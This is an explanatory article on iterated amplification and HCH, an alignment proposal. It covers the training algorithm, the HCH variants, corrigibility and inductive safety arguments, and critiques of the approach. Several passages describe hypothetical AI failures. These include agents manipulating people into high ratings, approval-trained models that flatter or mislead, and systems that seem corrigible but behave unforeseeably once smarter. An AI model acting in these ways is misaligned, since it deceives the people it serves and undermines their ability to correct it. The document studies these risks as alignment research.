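# Iterated amplification and HCH as built on a model of human deliberation

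## How iterated amplification works and what HCH is

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI system to answer questions that are too hard for one person to answer or grade. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of the system, the system learns to give those assisted answers by itself, and the cycle repeats with the more capable system. Paul Christiano developed the idea in blog posts, and Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei turned it into a working algorithm at OpenAI in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). The method is based on an idealized process called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", in which a person can ask copies of themselves questions, and those copies can ask further copies, without end.

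AI alignment researchers disagree about whether HCH is the right target. Some think a careful person who can consult unlimited copies of themselves is about the best target anyone has proposed. Others think an imitated person is an unreliable basis for an AI system. A third group would trust the rules for splitting up questions, regardless of who or what applies them.

### Why train on assisted answers

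Training needs some measure of how good each output was. For the board game Go a program can supply it, because the rules settle who won. For labelling photographs a person can supply it, by giving the right label or by judging the system's attempts. Christiano and colleagues were after tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these, or take in enough of what is going on to judge an agent that does. The paper sorts its examples by where the signal comes from and by whether the system learns from example answers (supervised learning) or from rewards for what it does (reinforcement learning):

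| Source of the signal | Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm | Learning data structures | Playing games |
| A person | Classifying images | Driving "well" |
| Beyond a person | Long-term prediction | Designing a transit system |

A system can't learn much about the last row by waiting to see how things turn out, because the results come too slowly. Economic growth, for example, takes years to show whether a policy worked. Developers tend to use something measurable that correlates with what they want instead, such as customers' reported satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. An agent that learns to maximize those scores may keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. Iterated amplification is an attempt to build a proper signal for the last row from the signals for the rows above it.

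### The training algorithm

H is the person and X is the model in training. H can break a question into subquestions, give each one to a copy of X, and use the copies' answers to answer the original question. Splitting a question and combining the answers is called *decomposition*. In the paper, Amplifyᴴ(X) denotes the team of H and several copies of X. X learns from the team's answers the way a model would ordinarily learn from H's.

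A person can't sit through every question that training takes, so there is also H', a model that learns to imitate H's part of the work. Four processes run side by side:

1. Draw a question Q from a chosen pool. H asks a subquestion Q₁ that would help with Q, X returns an answer A₁, and this goes on for a fixed number k of subquestions, after which H writes the final answer A. Store the whole transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
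2. Train H' on the transcripts to predict H's decisions: which subquestion H asked at each point, and what final answer H gave.
3. Draw more questions from the pool, let H' and copies of X answer them together in the same manner, and keep each question with its answer.
4. Train X on those pairs, so that it learns to give directly the answer that the team needed several steps to reach.

The last of these is *distillation*. H' has a smaller job than X, since it only has to ask the next question or combine answers, so the paper predicts that it will need much less data. H' still has to be retrained as X changes, because H will respond differently to a sensible subanswer than to gibberish.

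Gibberish is what H gets at the start, because X begins by answering at random. H can answer some easy questions unaided, and X picks those up. H can then use X for the easy parts of slightly harder questions, and X picks those up too. One of the paper's test tasks shows the pattern. Take a fixed shuffle of 64 items and ask where item x ends up after k rounds of it. Anyone who can look up the result of a single round can work out two or three rounds without help. For six rounds, ask X where x lands after three, then ask X where an item in that position lands after three more. For seven, add one lookup. Each layer of splitting doubles the reach, so five layers cover everything up to 63 rounds. (A hand-written program played H in these experiments, and X learned this and four other toy tasks almost as fast as it would have from the correct answers.)

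*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes the method as a series of separate rounds. A system Xₖ answers the simpler questions, the user combines its answers into a guess at the answer to the hard one, and a stronger system Xₖ₊₁ trains on that guess. It is a guess because nobody has the true answer to check it against. The method's nearest relative is the training of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, in which a network also learns from a stronger process that uses the network. AlphaZero's stronger process is a search with an outside aim, winning the game, but in iterated amplification only H's way of splitting questions and combining answers determines what counts as a good answer. The hope for safety, or *alignment rationale*, is that if H would take and endorse every step, a system that learns from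 those steps should pick up H's aims along with the competence.

The finished X, however, answers in one go instead of carrying out those steps. Each round of training splits questions only one level deep, and the procedure X learns will generally not mirror the one that produced its training data. X may find shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, since solving the pieces of a problem independently can be very wasteful. It also means that nobody can infer X's reasoning from H's.

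The 2018 version is also simpler than the wider plan. It trains X purely by supervised learning, though its authors suspect that many real applications would turn the team's judgments into a reward and train X to maximize it. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, Alex Zhu says it is a common misconception that the plan relies only on imitation. In Zhu's account, the team also questions the new agent about its reasoning, at random and in depth, and penalizes it for anything subversive.

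### What HCH is

Christiano, who posts as paulfchristiano (2018), defined HCH in *Humans Consulting HCH*, which first appeared in January 2016. In his example, a man named Hugh has a question-answering machine that gives exactly the answer Hugh would give if he had access to the machine. When Hugh consults it, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, which can consult another copy in turn. HCH is the whole arrangement. Christiano offered it as the best precise specification he had of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he said it has plenty of problems. Zhu explains the idea as what a person would think about a topic after thinking about it for an arbitrarily long time.

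Readers of the post asked how this process ends. If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, the result is an infinite tower of Hughs, none of whom does any work. A commenter, Vaniver, described a policy that avoids this, in which Hugh answers what he can and splits anything too complicated into smaller questions. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that he could prove it from lemmas A, B and C, and ask for a proof of each separately. The copy who receives A might ask for smaller lemmas, until some copy gets one he can prove. Copies can also report that they made no progress. The questions and answers form a *tree*, and each point where one copy works is a *node*.

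Nobody can run HCH, because it requires unlimited perfect copies of a person and, as another commenter, Rafael Harth, pointed out, everyone in the tree has to be frozen in time while the copies below them work. Even reduced versions are enormous. A third commenter, cousin_it, proposed a tree with ten levels in which each person thinks for one day and asks ten questions, which comes to about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of work. When asked what that could achieve, Christiano guessed something like getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least if messages may contain pointers (an extension discussed below), though he added that most people are less optimistic.

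### A small tree: two transit designs

Christiano and colleagues use the example of a city that has to choose between two designs for a public transit system. One could train a model to imitate people's verdicts, but those may be far from the best available. One could train it to predict how transit systems fare in the long run, but each new data point takes ten years to arrive. The alternative is to split the question up. A trimmed version of their decomposition looks like this:

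- Which design is better?
  - How useful is each?
    - Which routes and groups of users does each serve well or badly?
    - How many people could each carry, and how many would use it?
    - How long are the waits, and how common are delays?
  - What does each cost in total?
    - What would construction cost, judging by comparable projects?
    - What would maintenance cost over the years?
    - How should costs now trade off against costs later?
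  - What could go wrong with each?

Suppose, with invented figures, that the copy who gets the question about costs now and later asks what interest the city would pay on its debt and what the money would earn elsewhere. It is told four per cent and five per cent. Those are matters of fact, or at least of forecasting, but the copy also has to decide how much less the city should value future costs just because they come later, which research can't answer. Suppose it reports back "discount future costs at four per cent a year". The copy responsible for total cost combines this with the estimates for construction and maintenance and reports that the first design costs a fifth more.

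At the top, a person reads that the first design costs a fifth more, saves most commuters ten minutes a day, serves two outlying districts worse and might run over budget on a tunnel. Weighing the commuters against the districts is a value judgment, and so is deciding how much risk of an overrun to accept. Even the "fifth more" depends on someone's view of the future from two levels down, so values enter throughout the tree. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn these judgments while it learns to make sophisticated decisions.

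HCH is defined by the full tree of questions, but each training step covers only one question, for which H or H' gets the subanswers directly from X and writes an answer. X will only be useful for questions about maintenance costs if the training questions include some, and the designer has to make sure they do. The way a question is split doesn't have to be efficient. If the subanswers help at all, the team does better than X alone, and X can learn from the team's answers.

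### H, H', X and HCH

Arguments about iterated amplification go wrong easily because several of the things in it could pass for "the human".

| | What it is | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| H | The real person, who asks subquestions and combines answers | In the stored transcripts |
| H' | A model that imitates H's decisions at a single node | In producing X's training data |
| X | The model in training | As the helper, and as the finished product |
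| HCH | H with perfect copies of H, without end | Nowhere, except as a standard of comparison |

If H' never learns to ask about risks, the fault is in the imitation, and H may still be prudent. Showing that HCH would give wise answers does not by itself show that X would, because X only approximates HCH. Zhu stresses that no agent at any stage of the process thinks in a way that resembles HCH. The closest thing is the amplification step, where a team of copies divides up a task.

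Zhu also advises readers to picture a *corrigible* assistant at each node instead of a human. Such an assistant is an AI disposed to keep people informed and able to correct it. Christiano's original definition has a person at each node, and the choice between the two affects what an author needs to prove.

### Versions somebody could build

Christiano's post defines three realizable variants, each built around a method that exists or could exist:

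- HCHᴾ, for a prediction algorithm P, is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- max-HCHᴬ, for a reinforcement learning algorithm A, is the output A produces when it maximizes the evaluation of a human who can consult max-HCHᴬ.
- HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ is a market's forecast of what a human will say after consulting that same market.

The 2018 algorithm is close to the first of these, with X as P, except that H' usually replaces the human.

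Christiano warns that HCHᴾ is totally different from "P's prediction of HCH", although the two sound alike. In HCHᴾ, P predicts the answer of a real person who can consult P, an imperfect machine. That person can actually write an answer, and P can learn by comparing its prediction with it. To predict HCH, P would have to predict the output of an infinite ideal, which will never be available for comparison. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, an earlier wording of the post, makes this point about the reinforcement-learning version, where nobody can provide feedback on the scores HCH would assign, so conventional techniques can't train a system on them. HCHᴾ can be built, but Christiano expects it to make worse predictions in general, which makes sense because the person whose answer P predicts has only P's mediocre help.

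An even earlier post by Christiano on Arbital, *Implementing our considered judgment*, shows how the comparison would work in practice. The machine handles 99 per cent of questions by prediction alone. In the remaining one per cent, the person works through a training question with the machine's help, and the result is added to the log the predictor learns from. Christiano first drew the training questions at random, but nearly all random strings are garbage, so a predictor could be right about 99.999 per cent of them and still be wrong about every question anyone cares about. He fixed this by drawing training questions from the predicted distribution of questions that come up in the work.

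None of the variants can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it. Christiano guessed that max-HCHᴬ could probably be as capable as its learner, but that the other two variants probably couldn't match the components inside them. He also thought that a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests.

### Weak and strong HCH

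In the version described so far, each exchange between copies consists of one question and one answer. People now tend to call this weak HCH, because Christiano later proposed a stronger version. According to *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by Ought, a research organization that studied how people split up tasks, the post on strong HCH let a copy send follow-up messages to a copy it had already consulted and include pointers to other copies in its messages. In the transit tree, the person at the top could go back to whoever estimated the total cost and ask whether the figure includes buying land. They could also send the risk question to a new copy with a pointer to the capacity forecaster, who still has all the workings, instead of a summary of the forecast.

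Zhu describes strong HCH slightly differently, as copies that can talk to one another directly and read and write a shared external memory. The name "HCH" is easy to misread because, according to Zhu, most people in 2018 used it to mean the weak version, while Christiano used it to mean the strong one.

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 post, makes the difference precise by replacing the person with a program that can do only a modest amount of work per question (its running time is polynomial in the question's length). The program can still carry out a very long computation by performing one step and then asking a copy to continue. If questions are plain text, the whole working memory has to fit in the question, which limits its size. Pointers remove this limit because the question only has to include a pointer to the memory. The post proves that strong HCH can solve any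 problem that a computer can solve at all (the class R). A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, improved the post's result for weak HCH, showing that it can solve any problem that a computer can solve in exponential time (the class EXP).

A commenter on the earlier post objected that these proofs assume a perfectly trained model. If no physical machine can solve problems outside P (roughly, the class of problems with an efficient algorithm), then no training run will produce that model, and a safety argument about it doesn't cover the models people build. Another commenter replied that it is still useful to know what happens at the optimum. Both points seem right. The proofs show what pointers add in principle, but they leave open how close training comes to the perfect model, with or without them.

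### When the definition leaves the answer open

Every chain of questions so far has ended, but the definition doesn't require this. Christiano's early post sets up the mathematics with a function J that returns an answer to any question. Let R(J) be the answers a person would give after working for a few days with J available to consult. If R(J) = J, further reflection changes nothing, and J counts as the person's considered judgment. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists if J may answer partly at random, but not that there is only one.

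Suppose the person answers a question by asking J the same question and repeating the reply. The condition then holds whether J says "yes" or "no", because the person gives the same answer. Longer loops have the same problem. If a chess position can recur, someone who works through the possible moves without noticing the loop may reach any verdict on the position, and that verdict will support itself.

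The worrying solutions involve persuasion. Christiano imagined a "virus" V, an answer that makes anyone who reads it answer V to whatever question they were asked. If every copy returns V, all the answers are consistent. He thought this extreme case unlikely, since a person can answer some questions without consulting anyone, and there may be no text that affects readers this way. He took weaker forms more seriously, particularly where the person searches through huge numbers of candidate answers or lets questions lead back to themselves. An answer with surprising effects on readers could then spread through related questions even if it wasn't copied exactly.

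One remedy is to require *well-founded* questions, meaning that every chain of subquestions ends. The person answers the last question in each chain without help, and those answers determine the ones above them, up to a single answer at the top (or a single probability distribution over answers, if the person is partly random). This requirement rules out some useful strategies, such as finding a good plan and then asking again for the best plan in case something better comes back. In the early post, Christiano preferred to allow such strategies and scrutinize each step very closely, with well-founded questions as the fallback.

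When cousin_it raised the brainwashing answer in a comment on the HCH post, Christiano agreed that without well-founded questions there is a class of solutions. He wrote that if one of them is bad, somebody has to rule it out, and that he "wouldn't count on a method magically finding the answer."

The 2018 paper contains a small example of such work. One of its tasks is to find the shortest route between two points in a network. To answer "what is the first stop on the way from x to y?", the program in H's place first asks X the same question. It then gets a second candidate, which half the time is a random neighbour of x, discards any candidate that isn't next to x, and, if both remain, asks X which is closer to y. If the program simply repeated X's first reply, any answer would be consistent. The extra steps repeatedly compare a wrong answer with candidates that can replace it, at least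 as long as X's answers about distance are sound.

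## The case for copies of a human as the training target

Nobody can write down everything people value precisely enough for a powerful system to pursue it unsupervised. Christiano instead specifies a process for finding out what they value, with a person as the judge at every step. He used HCH, his best precise statement of a person's enlightened judgment, as the standard for buildable versions. In the best case, those versions are as capable as the learning algorithm inside them and agree with the person's enlightened judgment "as evaluated by HCH". He added the condition that the person should be "suitably prudent and wise".

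### Defining a goal by what someone would conclude

The approach is older than HCH. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to specify a complete goal for an AI without listing any values. *Indirect normativity* is Nick Bostrom's term for telling a system how to find the right standard instead of giving it the standard. Christiano's proposal starts with a mathematical model of one person's brain. It then describes a simulated environment where this person has powerful computers and centuries to think about what is good. The AI's goal is whatever measure of goodness the person settles on.

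In the general form given by *Indirect decision theory*, a post on Arbital, the value U(w) of a possible world w is how good the person would judge w to be "after an idealized process of reflection", and the AI should take the action with the highest expected U. The AI doesn't have to simulate this process. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post, compares the definition to "let n be the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is easy to state and very hard to compute. A mathematician can still say a good deal about n, and the hope is that an AI could likewise reason about what the person would probably conclude.

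Christiano claimed that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that a system could pursue it without further restrictions and not obviously cause a catastrophe. He did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

Many choices in building the simulation look technical but are about values. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but the capacity to suffer is part of what makes people care about others. Christiano himself later also worried that an AI might be able to gain power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition, and that the simulated people might reach bad conclusions because they would live so differently from real ones.

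HCH keeps the idea but changes the setting. Instead of reflecting for centuries, each copy in the tree works on one question for an hour or a few days, in conditions a real person could be in, so a developer can compare a single node with a real person. That seems a clear improvement on the 2012 version, but it doesn't make HCH right by definition. Critics of indirect normativity pointed out that people can already describe ways an idealized process might go wrong, such as participants giving in to social pressure. If outsiders can recognize a bad result, then a good result can't be defined only as whatever the process concludes.

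### Why the goal needs a person

Christiano and colleagues say the human must be involved because there is no external objective to guide learning. The goal exists only in how the person splits questions and weighs the answers, so someone who cared less about commuters and more about outlying districts would give X a different goal.

The best-known alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes a person's behavior and infers what reward they seem to be pursuing. For tasks beyond human scale, however, the system would have to predict what people would prefer without their cognitive limits. Christiano and colleagues object that this requires an extremely complex model of human thinking, and that the data can't identify the right model because nobody observes people's true preferences.

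*Normative assumptions*, a post from a series on this problem, describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward the person cares about and p is how rationally or irrationally they pursue it. We can observe only the behavior that p and R produce together. Suppose a commuter keeps taking the slower of two trains. She may like the view, or she may want to get home quickly and have misread the timetable. At the extreme, someone who cares about R and always picks the option that maximizes it behaves exactly like someone who cares about −R and always picks the option that minimizes it, so we can't tell them apart however many of their choices we observe.

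Something other than behavior has to narrow down the pairs. One assumption the post considers is that a choice was a mistake if people say they regret it. But people don't always mean it, and a system with only this assumption would try to minimize regret. One could also ask people whether their regret was genuine, which would rule out more pairs but require the further assumption that their answers are correct.

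Iterated amplification avoids this problem, which nobody knows how to specify, because it needs no theory of which human choices are mistakes. The person does the reasoning, in steps small enough to do well. The method therefore relies heavily on the person's judgment and keeps the person's biases. If H always underrates the risk of construction delays, every copy of H does too, and the method has no model of error to correct for it.

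The toy experiments of 2018 support the prediction that imitating H takes much less data than learning the whole task. Learning the tasks from correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while learning to split the questions took tens of thousands. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more examples, but they think the gap will remain, since splitting a task is easier than solving it without help. The experiments used a hand-written program in place of H, so they don't show how much of a person's time the method needs.

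### Safety by induction

An induction proves something for every stage of a process by showing that it holds at the start and that each stage passes it on to the next. The safety argument has the same structure. Write Xₙ for the model after n rounds of training and call a system trustworthy if the person could rely on it to act in their interest:

1. H answering alone is trustworthy.
2. If Xₙ is trustworthy, then so is the team of H and several copies of Xₙ.
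3. If that team is trustworthy, then so is Xₙ₊₁, the model that learns from its answers.

If all three steps hold, the model is trustworthy after any number of rounds, however capable it becomes. The third step is unnecessary for HCH itself, because perfect copies don't have to learn anything. The copies at the bottom of the tree answer alone, and those at every level above work with trustworthy helpers.

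In the Arbital post on considered judgment, Christiano gives a case where the induction is a proof. The question is whether White can win from a given chess position. If the position is checkmate, the person reads off the answer. Otherwise the person asks about each position that White could move to and concludes that White wins if any of those is a win. If the subanswers are correct and the game doesn't loop, this answer is also correct, and so is every answer in the tree. But "trustworthy" is much vaguer than "correct", and small distortions that each look harmless might add up over many rounds.

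Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, tried to deal with such distortions. He uses "corrigible" broadly, for an AI that keeps people informed and able to correct it, and also helps them clarify what they want and remain in control. Most agents with slightly wrong preferences would build successors with the same wrong preferences. A corrigible agent would instead try to give its successors the overseer's preferences, because even a rough idea of what the overseer wants includes wanting the AI to get better at it. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that anything that starts out close enough moves closer. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, a follow-up from 2022, presents this as his reason for thinking corrigibility safer than ambitious value learning (getting an AI to learn everything people value).

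Amplification can also cause drift, since a team may end up with different aims from its members. Christiano argues that a team will try to correct this drift unless it is large enough to destroy the team's corrigibility. He therefore treats corrigibility as an "inductive invariant", a property that every round preserves. Developers can then worry about distinct failures instead of every slight deviation. But if each round had an independent one per cent chance of destroying corrigibility, the chance of corrigibility surviving a hundred rounds would be only about 37 per cent.

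Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced the concept of corrigibility to AI research, doubts that anyone should rely on a version that people can't formalize and check. A system might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in unforeseen ways once it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano replied that people would supervise the system's steps of reasoning, and corrigibility would become part of how it reasons rather than a principle it thinks about and might reinterpret. He also thinks that recognizing when a person is being misled is easier than devising the deception, so a system should get better at recognizing it as it gets smarter.

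He was frank about the gaps. *Corrigibility* opens with a warning that it is rambling and describes its central argument as "not at all formal". Christiano also conceded that corrigibility learned from examples can fail in unfamiliar situations, like anything else a model learns, so it can't be the protection against such failures. (He considered adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the system misbehave, the most plausible remedy.)

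The basin also depends on whether the AI is meant to serve the user's original preferences or their current ones. An AI could answer all of a user's questions honestly and still leave them convinced of something false. If it is meant to serve the original preferences, nothing pulls it back to the user's original belief. If it is meant to serve the current ones, the basin may well exist, but the original user might not have accepted the outcome. Christiano's argument is strongest when the AI makes small errors in understanding a person whose own views don't change.

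### Hubinger's argument from perfect imitation

In 2020, Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, asked what the model would be like if training succeeded perfectly, rather than following a property through each round. Training adjusts a model to reduce a score called the *loss*. Hubinger calls a loss function *outer aligned at optimum* if every model that reaches the lowest possible loss is at least trying to do what people want.

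No real training run reaches the optimum, but Hubinger cares about it because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once somebody optimizes hard for it. A loss function may work well for today's models and badly for stronger ones. If developers know that a model with optimal loss would be safe, they know that the link between loss and safety doesn't break down at the extreme. Hubinger acknowledged that models can still go wrong short of the optimum.

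Take a model that trains to match the answers of a person who can consult that same model. To match them perfectly, it has to say exactly what the person would say with its help. If every chain of questions ends, the result is HCH. (The training questions also have to keep expanding, because a model could match any fixed set and do something else everywhere else.)

If the model is instead trained to maximize the person's approval, the perfect version is a tree that alternates people with models, rather than a tree of people alone. Each model is trained to maximize the approval of a person who relies on more such models. People often approve of things that flatter or mislead them, so Hubinger doesn't consider this tree safe. He has a related doubt about debate, in which two models argue and a person decides who won. His reasons are that nobody knows what perfect play looks like and that some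 false claims are easier to defend than true ones.

Hubinger's argument therefore depends on HCH itself being safe. He considered the objection that a tree of people could start running arbitrary programs. By passing a computation along one step at a time, the copies could carry out something that none of them understands and that may pursue aims of its own. He answered that HCH is "just a bunch of humans" and that one can instruct them not to do this.

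A commenter thought this made it sound too easy. To protect against manipulative messages, some designs use a *low-bandwidth overseer*, a person who only sees inputs from a small, fixed set of short messages. People who see so little may only be able to do complex work by following a program step by step. Hubinger replied that forbidding them to do this might make HCH uncompetitive, but not unaligned. The commenter answered that alignment is then trivial, because one could tell everyone to refuse any question except simple arithmetic. Hubinger conceded the point and restated his claim to say that, with real people and careful instructions, HCH is more likely to turn out too weak than unaligned.

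This is a more plausible claim and a less comforting one, since developers who find their system too weak will be tempted to relax the instructions. Others in the discussion had further reservations:

- William Saunders, who also worked on amplification, would add a ban on searching through arbitrary text for whatever wins the most approval. He thought that writing such restrictions without crippling the system could take significant alignment research of its own.
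- Another commenter noted that human society is a bunch of humans too, and it frequently does things that no single intelligent person would decide to do.

Hubinger's definition gives odd results in some cases. *Prediction can be outer aligned at optimum*, a follow-up post, considers a predictor that assigns significant probability to being simulated by someone trying to influence its answers. If such a predictor counts as perfect, almost no loss function would meet the definition. The post suggests defining perfect performance so that the system already has correct information about whether it is in a simulation, and treating the remaining problem as one of *inner alignment*, meaning whether the trained model pursues what its training rewards.

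The definition also allows for honest mistakes, because it only requires that a model is trying to do what people want. Even so, the argument supports only the version of iterated amplification that trains by imitation, and Christiano has favored training on approval. According to a participant in a 2019 email discussion, he thought imitation would run into serious trouble once the team became too capable for the model to copy. If the model copies an excellent answer poorly, the result may not be useful.

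### How capable the tree has to be

The case rests on capability as well as safety. Training can improve the model X as long as its answers to subquestions help the human H at all. Christiano and colleagues expect that, if all goes well, X will come to approximate an exponentially large team of copies of H.

Even if every round improves X, the total improvement may be limited. If the first round improves X by one unit, the second by half a unit, the third by a quarter and so on, the total never exceeds two units. Expecting a system to outperform experts therefore requires a stronger assumption about what people can achieve together in small steps.

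Christiano's Arbital post argues that a four-year-old who could consult their own considered judgment would still be hopeless at political economy, and so might an adult who had only a few seconds per question. An adult with a few days can ask "how should I approach this question?" and use the reply. They can also ask for flaws in a plan, and if they can recognize the better of two plans, they can find the best of many by comparing them in pairs. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that adults are past a threshold beyond which such methods can get them to almost any level of ability. In a comment on paulfchristiano's HCH post, Rafael Harth describes this in terms of two settings, the person h and the time t that each copy gets. He says it is unclear whether any person with an hour per question would produce superhuman answers.

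Supporters often explain the stronger claim by saying that a large tree does what one person would do with a very long time to think. Ajeya Cotra, who has written about aligning systems that outperform people, used the example of buying a house. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 200 cities with 24 neighborhoods each, and 24 things to check in every neighborhood, from safety to the price per square foot. At an hour per check, the 115,200 checks would take one person working 2,000 hours a year almost 58 years. Copies working in parallel could do them all in one hour. Other copies would combine the results into a verdict on each neighborhood, and 13 rounds of pairwise comparison would pick a winner from the 4,800.

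A skeptical reader asked why anyone thought HCH gives the same benefits as long thought, since he saw no reason to expect anything remotely similar. After hearing the house example, he concluded that people were simply assuming problems can be split up. Cotra agreed that, in an alignment scheme, the assumption is that judging an AI's proposed action can be split into manageable questions.

Christiano said that the comparison between HCH and "a human thinking for 10,000 years" holds "if all goes well", and nobody knows whether it will. He added that the phrase itself isn't clear, and that HCH is a way of making it precise. The phrase also suggests a person whose values stay intact throughout. Proponents of HCH have to argue that this would happen, and it would be just as uncertain if somebody lived that long. Another participant thought the comparison needn't be literally true, because for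 safety it is enough if a large team of copies of a non-expert can match an expert. If 2¹⁰⁰ copies of a business owner can draft a contract as well as someone who already knows how, it doesn't matter whether their work resembles one person's long reflection.

This weaker version is easier to defend because it can be tested one task at a time. The house example supports it only where the pieces are fairly independent, such as checking prices and checking crime figures. Some questions also need facts that thought alone can't supply, such as the exact mass of Mars. Christiano thinks this matters little for a machine that asks what to do next, since the right answer may be to run an experiment.

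### The premises

The case depends on four premises:

- People can decompose hard questions. If they can't, HCH may still be safe, but only in the way that a system restricted to arithmetic is safe.
- Their judgment stays stable. A copy who sees only the question about discounting future costs has to decide it as the same person would with the whole transit plan in view. Otherwise there are two verdicts, and nothing in the definition says which is the enlightened one.
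- Errors don't build up. Christiano's Arbital post compares this to computing with unreliable parts, where a correction step only helps if it removes more errors than it introduces. His intuition is that careful people can manage this.
- The model keeps to what the person would do, including on questions and subanswers that no person has looked at. The third step of the induction assumes this, and Hubinger's argument establishes it only for a perfect imitation.

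## The case against building on an imitated human

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, described the HCH tree in 2022 as an infinite bureaucracy, and he expects it to fail for the reasons real bureaucracies fail. Supporters of HCH describe the tree instead as one careful person with a very long time to think.

### The infinite bureaucracy

Wentworth had worked in and around several organizations as they grew and wanted to know why they went wrong. Most people in them meant well, but he concluded that they lacked good *interfaces*, meaning ways of dividing a problem so that someone working on one part needs to know little about the others. In the transit tree, one copy assesses a design's cost and another its usefulness. This works unless the cheapest tunnel route requires moving a station, which also affects how useful the design is. Wentworth thinks people are bad at finding new divisions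 that work, and that anyone who could do it reliably would make a lot of money.

People also have trouble recognizing good work in fields they don't know. Someone who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake probably can't tell who would be a good judge of experts either, and so on up the chain. Extra helpers don't fix this, because every node in HCH imitates a person and Wentworth expects them all to have these limits.

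One commenter thought it was unfair to compare HCH to a bureaucracy, because bosses in a bureaucracy give orders, while the person at the top of HCH weighs reports. Wentworth replied that real organizations work that way too. Bosses can't foresee every case, so their subordinates make judgment calls, as judges do with a vague statute. Government intelligence agencies, like HCH, exist to inform the decisions of whoever is at the top, and in his experience such bodies are no less dysfunctional than other organizations.

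Others objected that companies regularly do things no individual could, largely by dividing up the work. Wentworth accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide work successfully, but he argues that an alignment strategy needs nearly all of its subproblems to divide well, and that a single one that doesn't can ruin the result.

### Whether shared goals would help

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his work on decision theory, thought Wentworth was relying too much on experience with human institutions. Real employees are expensive and have different interests, so organizations have to limit what they spend on coordination, whereas HCH has unlimited copies of one person. Wei Dai pointed out that economists' explanations of why large firms exist, or why monopolies do damage, all depend on people wanting different things. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiencies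 in their models disappear, and the models no longer explain why anyone joins a firm instead of selling their work on the open market.

Wentworth studied the same theories and drew a different lesson. He thinks a major obstacle is *credit assignment*, or working out which contributions made a result good or bad. He thinks this information matters at least as much as the rewards economists usually focus on. Even if everyone in an economy shared one goal, builders would still need something like a price for steel to know how badly others needed it.

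Another participant in the discussion described a shared house early in the pandemic whose members spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching COVID. The charge saved them work because they no longer had to argue about how one person's risk compared with another's convenience. It wasn't meant to stop cheating, since they all trusted each other to report honestly.

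Wei Dai didn't dispute this, but he noted that people with conflicting interests also misstate their prices, which prevents some deals that would benefit everyone. He added that working out other people's costs may take a lot of labor, but HCH has unlimited free labor. He asked why that, combined with shared values, would still not be enough.

Wentworth's answer came mainly from experience. He had worked at startups of about 20 people where hardly anyone was competing for credit, and they had plenty of coordination problems anyway. People also tend to hide evidence against their own answers by reflex, and copies would have the same reflex. (He also expects persuasive messages to crowd out accurate ones on the way up the tree.)

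Startups are only weak evidence about HCH because colleagues, unlike copies of one person, don't share memories and a way of thinking. Wentworth's point about recognizing expertise is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If H can't tell good chemistry from bad, a million copies of H can't either, unless they can first learn the chemistry.

In a further reply, a commenter argued that HCH could spend more than 99 per cent of its effort on checking, with many teams trying different approaches and criticizing each other, as in science. On this view, Wentworth has shown only that HCH would be inefficient, which its supporters already accept. The commenter thought Wentworth's objection was a bigger problem for iterated amplification than for HCH, because a real training process doesn't have the resources for such elaborate checks.

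Wentworth answered that someone has to know how to make the checking useful, because H can't tell from watching the tree whether it is asking the right questions unless H already knows what they are. He also complained that supporters meet each new problem with "well the humans can just do X", which implies a long, unwritten list of things people must get right. The commenter agreed that there is such a list and said it was the reason for having a human in the system. He was "pretty confident" that a hand-picked team acting as H would find what was needed, and he doubted that anyone relying on people could honestly claim more.

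Wentworth accepted one difference between HCH and a company. A company has to train each employee to follow a complicated procedure, but if the same model works at every node, developers only need to establish the procedure once. He thought that if this is why HCH would work better than existing institutions, its supporters should put it at the center of their proposals and test it on people now.

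### Good people running a machine they don't understand

In 2018 Yudkowsky raised the worry that people in the tree might carry out a computation none of them understands, a problem Hubinger later hoped to solve with instructions. Yudkowsky compared the tree to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which someone who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules for manipulating symbols. If the person ordered food at a restaurant by following such rules, their own taste wouldn't affect the order. Likewise, Yudkowsky argued, good people who carry out single steps of a large computation can't make it serve good ends if they can't tell what it is for.

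Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that uses information about the curvature of the error without writing out the full table of second derivatives. He asked how workers who each start out knowing only arithmetic, live for one day and can learn algebra by the evening could invent this method, no matter how many of them worked in sequence. He could imagine them doing it by mechanically running a program for a smarter mind, but then their decency would not affect what that mind did.

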